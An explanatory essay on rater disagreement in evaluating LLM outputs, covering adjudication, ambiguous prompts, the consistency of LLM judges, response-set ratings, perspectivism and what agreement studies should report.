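Adjudication means choosing one final answer when raters disagree, whether by discussion, majority vote or another expert's decision. It can be necessary because evaluations often need a single answer for each item, but it does not show that the raters would now agree on other items.

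In *AI's ability to interpret unlabeled anatomy images and supplement educational research* (Hyeamang, Sekhar and colleagues, 2025), two pairs of anatomists graded chatbot answers from 0 to 2. When a pair disagreed, a member of the other pair graded the answer without seeing the first two grades, and the most common of the three grades became final. For four items, all three grades differed, so another anatomist decided.

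The researchers calculated kappa from the original grades and got 0.754 and 0.890 for factual accuracy. After adjudication, every answer had a single grade, but reporting that as perfect agreement would have been wrong. Im also resolved all 80 remaining disagreements in a meeting and kept the earlier labels, so anyone can still calculate how far the two raters agreed on their own.

Adjudication can reveal a gap in the criteria. In that meeting, Im and the second rater added a rule for customers who confirm a request and then leave before the agent carries it out, and they applied it to seven conversations. The rule could improve agreement in a later study, but testing that would require new ratings.

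### When the instruction has two readings

Raters can learn from training that they read an instruction differently, but not which reading is right. If clinicians discuss the instruction "show temporary medication," they may soon notice that some of them take it to mean drugs given in the hospital and others take it to mean drugs to take at home. Someone then has to decide what the summary is for and which drugs its readers need to see.

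If the raters decide for themselves, they may well choose the more popular reading. Suppose 69% of them favor the home reading, but the prompt writer meant the hospital one. Before the discussion, 57% of pairs agree and 31% of raters judge by the intended standard. If everyone then adopts the home reading, agreement rises to 100%, and a team that measured only agreement would consider the session a success even though no rater now judges by the intended standard.

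Frame-of-reference training avoids this only if the experts who set the reference scores know which reading is intended. Röttger and colleagues similarly argue that writing prescriptive guidelines means choosing one view, which can exclude people who are not involved in the choice. For a discharge summary, the GPs who will use it and the hospital doctors who wrote the letters should probably both be involved in the decision.

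It also matters where the decision is written down.

| Where it is written | Raters | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Those at the meeting may agree, but new raters will not know of it | May follow the other reading |
| In the rating criterion only | All raters can apply the same reading | Gets marked down for breaking a rule that the prompt did not contain |
| In the prompt, and in any criterion based on it | All raters can apply the same reading | Can follow the intended reading |

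Decisions about what the output should contain therefore belong in the prompt, and decisions about how to score it belong in the criterion. Once the prompt is changed, the model has to produce new summaries, because the old ones came from an instruction that allowed both readings. Im's rule about agents that correct their own mistakes belongs in the criterion, since it covers how raters count a mistake and does not change what the agent should do.

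## Do LLM judges handle unclear instructions better?

LLM judges can apply an unclear instruction more consistently than people do, but there is little evidence that they are better at identifying its intended meaning. There are three separate questions: whether a judge gives an item the same rating each time, whether it agrees with other LLM judges, and whether it agrees with people.

All three kinds of agreement can look good when a prompt has two readings. Suppose again that 69% of people choose reading A, the other 31% choose reading B, and the output satisfies only A. A judge that always follows A would produce these figures:

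| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The judge with itself | 100% |
| The judge with another judge that follows A | 100% |
| The judge with a randomly chosen person | 69% |
| Two randomly chosen people | 57% |
| The judge with the prompt writer, who meant B | 0% |

The judge agrees with people more often than those people agree with each other, but only because it always chooses the most common interpretation. Adding judges with the same default would not reveal the problem.

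### Repeating the same rating

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight models as judges three times on the same items, with the same prompt and settings. On SummaC, the models judged whether a summary was consistent with its source article. On MT-Bench, they picked the better of two chatbot conversations or called a tie. The first two columns show each judge's agreement with itself as Krippendorff's alpha. The last three show its accuracy on SummaC against human labels, where guessing would score 50%.

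| Judge | SummaC, alpha | MT-Bench, alpha | One run | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Even Qwen3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the MT-Bench comparisons. A majority vote over the runs raised accuracy by one to three points, as one would expect if some of the variation is random.

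Turning off sampling makes a model give the same output every time. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that this hurts accuracy, but the drops of 0.2 to 0.7 points are no larger than the standard deviation between single runs. A stronger objection is that it guarantees perfect self-agreement, which can hide that the judge was almost equally likely to choose either of two readings.

Unstable ratings don't necessarily mean the instruction is unclear, either. Haldar and Hockenmaier ask whether the rating tasks are poorly defined, but did not test clearer versions. In a third task, using the SummEval summaries, all three LLM judges rated fluency inconsistently. The human experts had agreed fairly well on fluency (alpha 0.59) and much less on relevance (0.40), so the judges' inconsistency was a poor guide to where people disagreed.

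A very stable judge can also disagree with people. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) had four models score 122 short case summaries, written by medical students, on six criteria. Each model scored everything five times under each of four prompts, at temperature 0. Given only the rubric and the case, Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, had a Fleiss' kappa of 1.00 across its five runs but gave the experts' exact score only 59% of the time. The much smaller Mistral 7B, given a more detailed prompt, matched the experts slightly more often (60%), with a kappa of only 0.52 across runs.

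One of the six criteria was the use of "semantic qualifiers," clinical terms such as "acute" or "radiating" that describe a patient's complaint. Claude's agreement with the experts on this criterion, measured by a variant of Gwet's coefficient, was 0.33 in every run. It rose to 0.71 when the prompt included three scored examples with reasons and asked for step-by-step thinking. A consistent difference between Claude's reading of the criterion and the experts' would explain this well. The two experts had discussed 25 practice summaries before they began and settled later differences by discussion, so they may have shared rules that were not in the rubric. Claude could have learned some of these rules from the examples.

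### Two judges with the same rubric

Two LLM judges can apply the same criteria very differently. In *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence*, Dinc and Ardic (2026) had four models answer 40 invented cases of blood vessel disease, mostly about which device to use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o then scored every answer from 0 to 2 on six criteria. The table shows the totals out of 480.

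| Answers written by | Scored by Claude | Scored by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 455 | 409 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 441 | 446 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 431 | 273 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 270 | 301 |

The ICC between the two judges was 0.153 (95% confidence interval 0.007 to 0.295). This is the single-rater value, so averaging the judges' ratings has not raised it.

Dinc and Ardic attribute the gap to two ways of reading the rubric. They found 15 errors in which Gemini mixed up the cases. They think Claude gave partial credit for good clinical reasoning even if it concerned the wrong patient, whereas GPT-4o gave almost none to an answer that didn't fit the case. Both standards are defensible. But Dinc and Ardic arrived at this explanation after seeing the scores, and some of their own figures fit it poorly.

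Claude gave Gemini's answers 79 of 80 points for matching the device to the patient's anatomy. If the 15 errors were in 15 different answers, at least 14 of those answers received full marks on this criterion. It seems more likely that Claude missed the mix-ups than that it interpreted "anatomical suitability" generously enough to accept them. Repeated ratings could have helped distinguish these explanations, but each judge scored each answer only once.

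A criterion called "reflection" is a better candidate for a difference in interpretation. Claude gave its own answers 41 of 80 points for it, and GPT-4o gave the same answers 75. Full marks required three things:

- an acknowledgment of uncertainty specific to the case
- at least one alternative treatment "if the primary strategy is contraindicated"
- a separate statement about the limits of the evidence.

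The second requirement is ambiguous. When there is no reason to avoid the main treatment, a judge could decide that the requirement does not apply, or it could expect the answer to say what to do if there were such a reason. Both judges gave full marks to only one answer, which was about a patient with a recent brain hemorrhage, for whom the standard treatment was too dangerous. That fits this explanation, though Dinc and Ardic do not propose it and one case is weak evidence.

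The exact ICC deserves little weight. The researchers had not kept the scores GPT-4o gave to individual answers from two of the four models, so they reconstructed them from totals. They also state that none of GPT-4o's own answers earned full marks for reflection, which is impossible if 40 answers earned 60 points. The study had no human raters, so it cannot show which judge was closer to what a clinician would want. It does show that the choice of judge can change a ranking, since Gemini came third with one judge and last with the other.

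### Texts that divide people also divide models

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* provides the best evidence on newer models. It covers 13 models dating from May 2024 to April 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, such as whether a United Nations speech presents climate change as a security threat. The three researchers, all doctoral students, rated the same texts with the same codebooks and did not discuss them.

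Models had difficulty with many of the same texts as people. In the seven studies with more reliable human ratings, models matched one rater on about 89% of the texts where the other two raters agreed and 66% of the texts where the other two disagreed. In the other seven studies, the figures were 81% and 65%. When two raters disagree on a yes-or-no question, the third always forms a majority with one of them, so the 66% is how often a model's rating matched the majority of the three.

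Models also disagreed more with each other on these texts. In the more reliable studies, two models picked at random matched on about 92% of the texts on which all three people agreed, and on about 73% of those that divided them. These percentages are converted from the published measure of disagreement. They don't show that models are more reliable than people, because by definition only one in three pairs of people matches on a text that divides them. But most models gave the same judgment on many of the texts that divided the human raters.

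A smaller test avoids this selection problem because its texts were chosen using the models' answers, not the people's. For two of the studies, the researchers took the 10 texts on which the models agreed most and the 10 on which they agreed least. Specialists with doctorates in political science then rated them. Pairs of specialists agreed on 93% of the first group but only 60% of the second, not far above a coin toss. The texts on which the models disagreed were hard even for experts.

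For most models, small changes to the prompt also altered the answer significantly more often on texts that people had disagreed about. A researcher can use this to look for unclear instructions before hiring any raters. The paper recommends running several models on a sample, having people review the texts on which the models disagree, and revising the codebook until clearer rules no longer help.

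In one study, researchers wrote a clearer codebook with explicit rules for what to include, what to exclude and how to treat mixed cases. It helped models as well as people. Several recent models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the three researchers, close to the researchers' agreement among themselves. LLM judges also agreed more when Malaviya and colleagues gave them added context. But two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse with the longer codebook.

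The paper concludes that capable models and attentive people are "observationally equivalent" as raters. In the seven less reliable studies, alpha was 0.28 among people and 0.29 to 0.44 between people and each model except Mistral 7B. This pattern would appear if a model followed the most common interpretation more consistently than any one person, or if it made fewer careless mistakes. Neither explanation implies that the model interprets the codebook as its author intended.

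GPT-5.5 also helped write most of the codebooks, which may have made them easier for models to follow. The researchers repeated the analysis with codebooks from three other projects. On sentences from party manifestos, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the original coders about as much as those coders agreed with each other (an alpha of about 0.44, compared with 0.45). The main result therefore does not seem to depend on who wrote the codebooks.

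### Ratings that allow more than one answer

All the comparisons so far allowed each rater only one answer per question. Guerdan and colleagues (2025) show that this restriction can make the wrong judge look best. They compare forced-choice ratings with response-set ratings, in which the rater marks every option that could reasonably apply. With response sets, a rater can answer a yes-or-no question with {yes}, {no} or {yes, no}.

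If a share f of the raters who find both answers reasonable tick "yes" on a forced-choice form, the two formats are related as follows:

ticked "yes" = only yes + f × both

ticked "no" = only no + (1 − f) × both

Guerdan and colleagues write this for any number of options as O = Fθ. Here θ lists the shares of raters with each response set, O lists the shares who tick each option, and F is the matrix that translates one into the other. For a yes-or-no question, F has two rows and three columns:

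| | Only yes | Only no | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ticks "yes"** | 1 | 0 | f |
| **Ticks "no"** | 0 | 1 | 1 − f |

By their theorem, one can recover θ from O only if the task is "fully specified," meaning that every permitted response set contains a single option. This holds even if raters make no careless mistakes and F is known. The proof uses the fact that the third column of F is a mixture of the first two, so different mixes of firm and undecided raters can produce the same ticks.

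Suppose 40% of raters tick "yes" and 60% tick "no," and everyone who finds both answers reasonable ticks "no." Then 40% accept only "yes," but the share who accept both could be anything from 0% to 60%.

This can lead to the wrong choice of judge, as an example from the paper shows. For an LLM, the percentages come from repeated runs on the same item.

| | Only yes | Only no | Both | If both, ticks | Forced choice: yes / no | Accepts yes / accepts no |
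|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 50% | 10% | No | 40% / 60% | 50% / 60% |
| Judge Z | 0% | 60% | 40% | Yes | 40% / 60% | 40% / 100% |
| Judge W | 40% | 50% | 10% | Yes | 50% / 50% | 50% / 60% |

On a forced-choice form, Judge Z matches people perfectly and Judge W does not. But Judge W has exactly the same response sets as people and only breaks ties differently. Judge Z never finds "yes" the only reasonable answer. The sum of squared differences in the last column is 0 for Judge W and 0.1² + 0.4² = 0.17 for Judge Z. (The paper prints 0.01 for Judge Z because it lists 60% instead of 100% for "no," but the ranking is the same.)

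The difference matters when someone acts on the ratings. If the question is whether a comment is toxic, and a website hides comments that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic, the website would hide this one based on ratings from people or Judge W, but show it based on Judge Z's.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how often such errors occur in 11 rating tasks on properties such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. The judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, Mistral Large, Mistral Small, DeepSeek Chat and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model rated every item ten times in each format. The researchers then picked the judge that agreed best with people by various measures and tested it on two practical jobs, filtering outputs and estimating how many have a given property.

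The models differed widely in how they handled unclear cases. For fluency, the estimated probability that a model would also accept the positive answer after choosing the negative one ranged from 0.10 to 0.53. A judge chosen for its agreement with forced-choice ratings could perform up to 30% worse than one chosen using response sets. In one comparison on fluency, a forced-choice measure favored GPT-3.5 Turbo over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a choice that added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent outputs.

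Guerdan and colleagues used real response sets from the models but simulated the human ones, because the existing datasets contained only forced-choice ratings. They ran the simulation under different assumptions about how people resolve doubt. They assumed that everyone who had ticked the negative answer was equally likely to accept the positive one too, and that people who had ticked the positive answer had no doubts. The 30% is therefore an example of what can happen, not an estimate of how wrong a typical evaluation is. The best forced-choice measure, which compares the full distribution of answers and not just the majority's, did almost as well as response sets until the probability of also accepting the positive answer reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

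The eight models are also old. Newer ones may resolve doubts more like people do, but the theorem holds for any rater, so even a better model cannot recover the missing information.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend making the rating form unambiguous where possible, for example by adding a "maybe" option that raters must choose whenever both answers are reasonable. In a simulation, one rating per item on such a form was as useful for choosing a judge as three on an ordinary form. Where changing the form is impractical, raters can rate a small sample twice, once choosing a single answer and once marking every answer they consider reasonable (a response set). This is enough to estimate how they choose a single answer when more than one seems reasonable. In the experiments, it worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every item.

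Response sets do not help with a rater, human or LLM, who sees only one reading and marks a single answer with confidence.

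## Is higher agreement always a better evaluation?

Higher agreement does not always mean a better evaluation. Clearing up a misunderstanding raises agreement and improves the evaluation, but replacing the question that matters with an easier one can raise agreement without improving the evaluation.

A rating is reliable if other raters would give much the same one, and valid if it measures what it should. High reliability does not guarantee validity, but low reliability limits it. If rating errors are random, a rating's correlation with any outside standard cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. For one Ghent clinician's yes-or-no answers, with a reliability of about 0.36, that limit is about 0.6.

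### The case for raising agreement

Disagreement among raters makes differences between models harder to see. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) compares a scoring system called JEV with several LLMs, partly on pairs of statements that people had also judged. Two human judgments of the same pair matched 75.2% of the time. No scorer could have matched more than 87.1% of the judgments, because it can match only one group when people split. JEV matched 80.1%, so a gap of a few points between systems is small compared with the disagreement among raters.

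Unreliable ratings also increase the number of outputs a study needs. If a single rater's reliability is 0.25, the variance of the scores is four times the variance of true quality. A study with one rating per output then needs about four times as many outputs to detect the same gap between two models as it would with perfectly reliable ratings.

In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) estimated how many ratings such a comparison needs. They built one artificial model by resampling human ratings and a worse one by randomly changing 30% of the first model's answers. On 350 chatbot conversations, all rated for safety by the same 123 people, a majority-vote comparison needed 5,000 ratings, with 40 raters per conversation, to detect the difference. Most evaluations use three to five raters per item. The number needed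 depends on the task, and for a dataset of toxic comments, one rater per comment was enough for the same comparison.

An unclear instruction can also make a model look worse than it is, since a form like the one in Ghent records only faults in the output. Results are also hard to repeat when raters are split. If 60% of all possible raters would say "yes," two separate panels of three reach opposite majorities 46% of the time. *Natural Language Generation* (2025), an overview of the field, notes that researchers cannot always reproduce human evaluations. It suggests poor reporting as one reason, but also questions whether a text has an objective quality to measure.

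### Perfect agreement about the wrong thing

Guerdan and colleagues describe a rule that would make raters agree almost perfectly: a comment is derogatory if it contains a word from a fixed list. They warn that a poor list would produce misleading results. Even a good list would miss an insult made of ordinary words.

The Ghent layout questions show a milder form of the problem. Median consensus on them was 96.8%, but the answers had no detectable relation to how good the clinicians thought a summary was. A study that asked only such questions would have reported excellent agreement and missed the medication errors.

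Sometimes an outside fact can settle whether a judgment is valid. Oster, Carney and colleagues (2013), in *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology*, point out that researchers can check radiologists' mammogram readings against whether breast cancer develops over the next two years. Such a test rarely exists for summaries, so somebody has to state what the summaries' readers need.

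Removing unclear prompts from a test also raises agreement, but it changes what the test measures. Real users ask "What is the best team in the league?", and a good model might ask which league they mean. A test with only clear prompts cannot measure whether a model does this. Guerdan and colleagues add that evaluators cannot simply drop ambiguous questions when testing for safety and harm, because many people consider judgments about safety and harm inherently subjective.

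Ratings with low agreement can still be useful. Kraus and Kroll compared two filters meant to keep controversial questions away from a company's chatbot. They took 50 questions that only the stricter filter had flagged and asked 80 people whether each required a subjective or value-based answer. Agreement (alpha) was 0.21. But each question had about 16 ratings, and if alpha is a fair estimate of one rater's reliability, the mean of 16 ratings has a reliability of about 0.81. The means leaned toward "yes," so Kraus and Kroll preferred the stricter filter. They wanted to know what users expected overall, which the means could show even though individual users often disagreed.

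### Repair or record?

Those who want to fix disagreement argue that the person who needs the output usually wants something in particular, so if competent raters understand the request differently, the prompt has left something out. A majority vote produces a score without fixing the prompt. Deschepper and colleagues, for example, held workshops to remove ambiguous wording from their prompt.

Perspectivism holds that differences between raters can be real information. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. Raters usually give their best judgment, but they may differ because a text is ambiguous or several answers are correct. Plank treats slips of attention as errors rather than variation. Keeping only a single "gold" answer discards information, so she asks researchers to publish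 every rater's answers and to compare models with the whole distribution. Xu and Jurgens, who survey more than 110 works, add that a majority vote can hide minority views.

Perspectivists can cite earlier research, described in *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), which found that people kept disagreeing about whether one sentence follows from another even as the number of ratings grew. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separated the effects of item difficulty, stable differences between raters, and interactions between items and raters. In its case study, also about inferences between sentences, disagreement was systematic rather than random.

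These findings are good evidence that carelessness does not explain all disagreement, but they do not show that the disagreement should be kept. Raters who interpreted the same instruction differently would also go on disagreeing, just as systematically.

Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) are sympathetic to perspectivism, but in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* they object that researchers often leave the limits of acceptable disagreement unstated. A rater may reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird," but not "cat," and someone has to decide which labels are acceptable. They also caution against explaining disagreement by demographics alone. In one study of hate speech, a rater's race helped predict disagreement, but gender and education did not.

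Xu and Jurgens warn that recorded disagreement may reflect confusion and fatigue as well as differences in perspective. They cite a study in which raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four tasks. Keeping every answer would preserve these inconsistencies along with the real differences.

### A medication list, a book and an insult

The repair position works best for the medication list. Whoever wrote "show temporary medication" presumably had one meaning in mind, and once that meaning is settled, a drug that belongs on the list is either there or missing. A GP has to know which drugs the patient should take, and it would not help to learn that 69% of clinicians read the instruction one way and 31% the other. A perspectivist could reply that GPs and specialists need different information, but that is a good reason to consult both before writing the prompt, or to write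 two prompts.

Even in the vitamin D case, fixing the prompt would not settle everything, because the letter did not say whether the patient should continue the drug. The best summary would probably point out this gap, and raters would need a rule for how to judge a summary that does this.

Suppose someone asks for "a good novel for a long flight," and the model suggests a 900-page family saga. One rater, Anna, loves the suggestion, and another, Ben, hates it. A clearer request might ask for a crime novel under 400 pages, and both would agree that the saga fails. But they could still disagree about a short crime novel, because they like different books. If a rule defined a good novel as one with at least four stars online, they would agree, but their ratings would no longer measure whether the person who asked would enjoy the book.

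Perspectivism is more useful here because averages hide differences in taste. If one suggestion gets 3 out of 5 from everyone and another gets 5 from half the raters and 1 from the rest, both average 3, but the second is a much better choice for a reader who resembles the raters who gave it 5. Raters can also disagree about a recommendation for reasons other than taste. Anna may be rating the book for herself while Ben imagines a typical passenger, which a clearer rating question could fix. They may also disagree about whether the novel exists, which is a question of fact.

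Judgments of offensiveness need both approaches. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ambiguous texts, which lack information needed to interpret them, from "polyphonic" texts, which allow several valid views. A post with a reclaimed slur is ambiguous until the reader knows who wrote it, so more context would help. "I hate boomers" is clear, but people differ on whether boomers can be a target of hate speech, and more context would not help with that.

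Whether higher agreement makes an evaluation better can depend on its purpose. A website that enforces a rule needs moderators to apply it in the same way, and detailed guidelines can achieve that. If the website wants to know how many readers a post would offend, the same guidelines would be unsuitable, because raters would report the rule instead of their own reaction. Raters should know whether they are applying a rule or reporting their reaction. Fleisig and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited.

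### Repair the wording, keep the rest

A middle position is to fix disagreements caused by unclear wording and keep those that remain once the wording is clear. Kraus and Kroll defend a version of it. They expect one right answer when raters count words, some reasonable disagreement when raters classify images by a guideline, and lasting differences when raters draw on their own beliefs, as when identifying sexist language. They recommend a small pilot study to find out whether disagreements come from mistakes, unclear guidelines or personal judgment.

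Besides a pilot, the study needs someone with authority over the prompt to decide what it means, and new raters to test the revised wording. It also needs a way to remove careless answers while keeping unpopular ones. Fleisig and colleagues suggest checking whether each rater answers consistently, and including a few control items on which no reasonable person would disagree. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical method that reduces noise while keeping differences between groups of raters, but the method requires knowing which group each rater belongs to.

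The panel also has to be large enough to include people with less common views. If 20% of readers hold a view, a random panel of three will include no one who holds it 51% of the time. The figure is 33% for five raters and 11% for ten.

The middle position seems the best default for a prompt whose author can say what it means. It works less well when clarifying a word also settles a moral question. A website could define hate speech to include attacks on people for their age. Raters would then largely agree about "I hate boomers," but only because the website had taken a side. Khurana and colleagues also give an example that is both ambiguous and polyphonic: "Wow, they are such a great community." Readers may disagree on whether it is sarcastic and, if so, how serious the insult is. Fleisig and colleagues recommend making choices about definitions openly, so that others can contest them.

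It is also hard to know when the wording is clear enough. If "clear" means that raters agree, then any disagreement counts as a sign of unclear wording, and none can be kept. A better test is whether raters explain the instruction the same way and apply it the same way to a few test cases. Even then, the remaining disagreement may include errors. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), a study of how people interpret unstated links between sentences, notes that misinterpretation also causes variation. It relies on third-person annotations of the cues behind each label to estimate how much.

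If researchers fix an unclear prompt written by a member of the public, they change the test. They can instead keep the prompt and clarify the rating criterion. For example, raters could judge whether the model asked a useful question or covered both meanings of the prompt.

### What a study should report

Many studies leave out the details that readers need to judge an agreement figure. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, checked 284 papers with human ratings of longer generated texts. Only about half included the raters' guidelines, and very few reported statistical confidence. Health researchers have had reporting guidelines for agreement studies, known as GRRAS, since 2011. Oster and colleagues found them helpful and suggested additions, such as defining the reference standard. For ratings of LLM outputs, a study should report at least the following:

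- The prompt and the rating criteria, word for word. A paraphrase may remove the very ambiguity that divided the raters.
- Reliability for one rater and for the panel's mean, with confidence intervals and the form of the coefficient. Readers need the figure that fits how they will use the ratings. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), for example, labels its single-rater coefficient "ICC(2,1)" and states that it measures absolute agreement.
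- Agreement on each item, preferably with every individual rating. Readers can then find the contested items and calculate other coefficients themselves. Mei and colleagues consider agreement figures possibly unnecessary if raters settle their differences by discussion, but the ratings from before the discussion are the only evidence of how far they agreed independently.
- The prevalence of each answer. In the study of delusions, alpha fell below zero for the four models on which raters agreed most, because those models' ratings hardly varied. In *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, experts approved of most answers, but the ICCs ranged from −0.18 to 0.05. These coefficients alone do not show whether the experts really disagreed.
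- The number of raters, how many items each person rated, and whether they worked independently. Ratings by the same person are not separate pieces of evidence. When Pandita and colleagues ignored this in one comparison, the p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large by chance) came out at 0.019 instead of 0.045.
- What happened to unclear items. Suppose pairs of raters match 95% of the time on 80 clear items and 50% of the time on 20 unclear ones. Dropping the unclear items raises agreement from 86% to 95%, although nobody has changed an answer. If the items stay in, Guerdan and colleagues suggest reporting a range for the model's score. A model that matches the gold label on 80% of items, when 10% of items have several correct answers, has a true score between 80% and 90%, provided that the gold labels are themselves correct.
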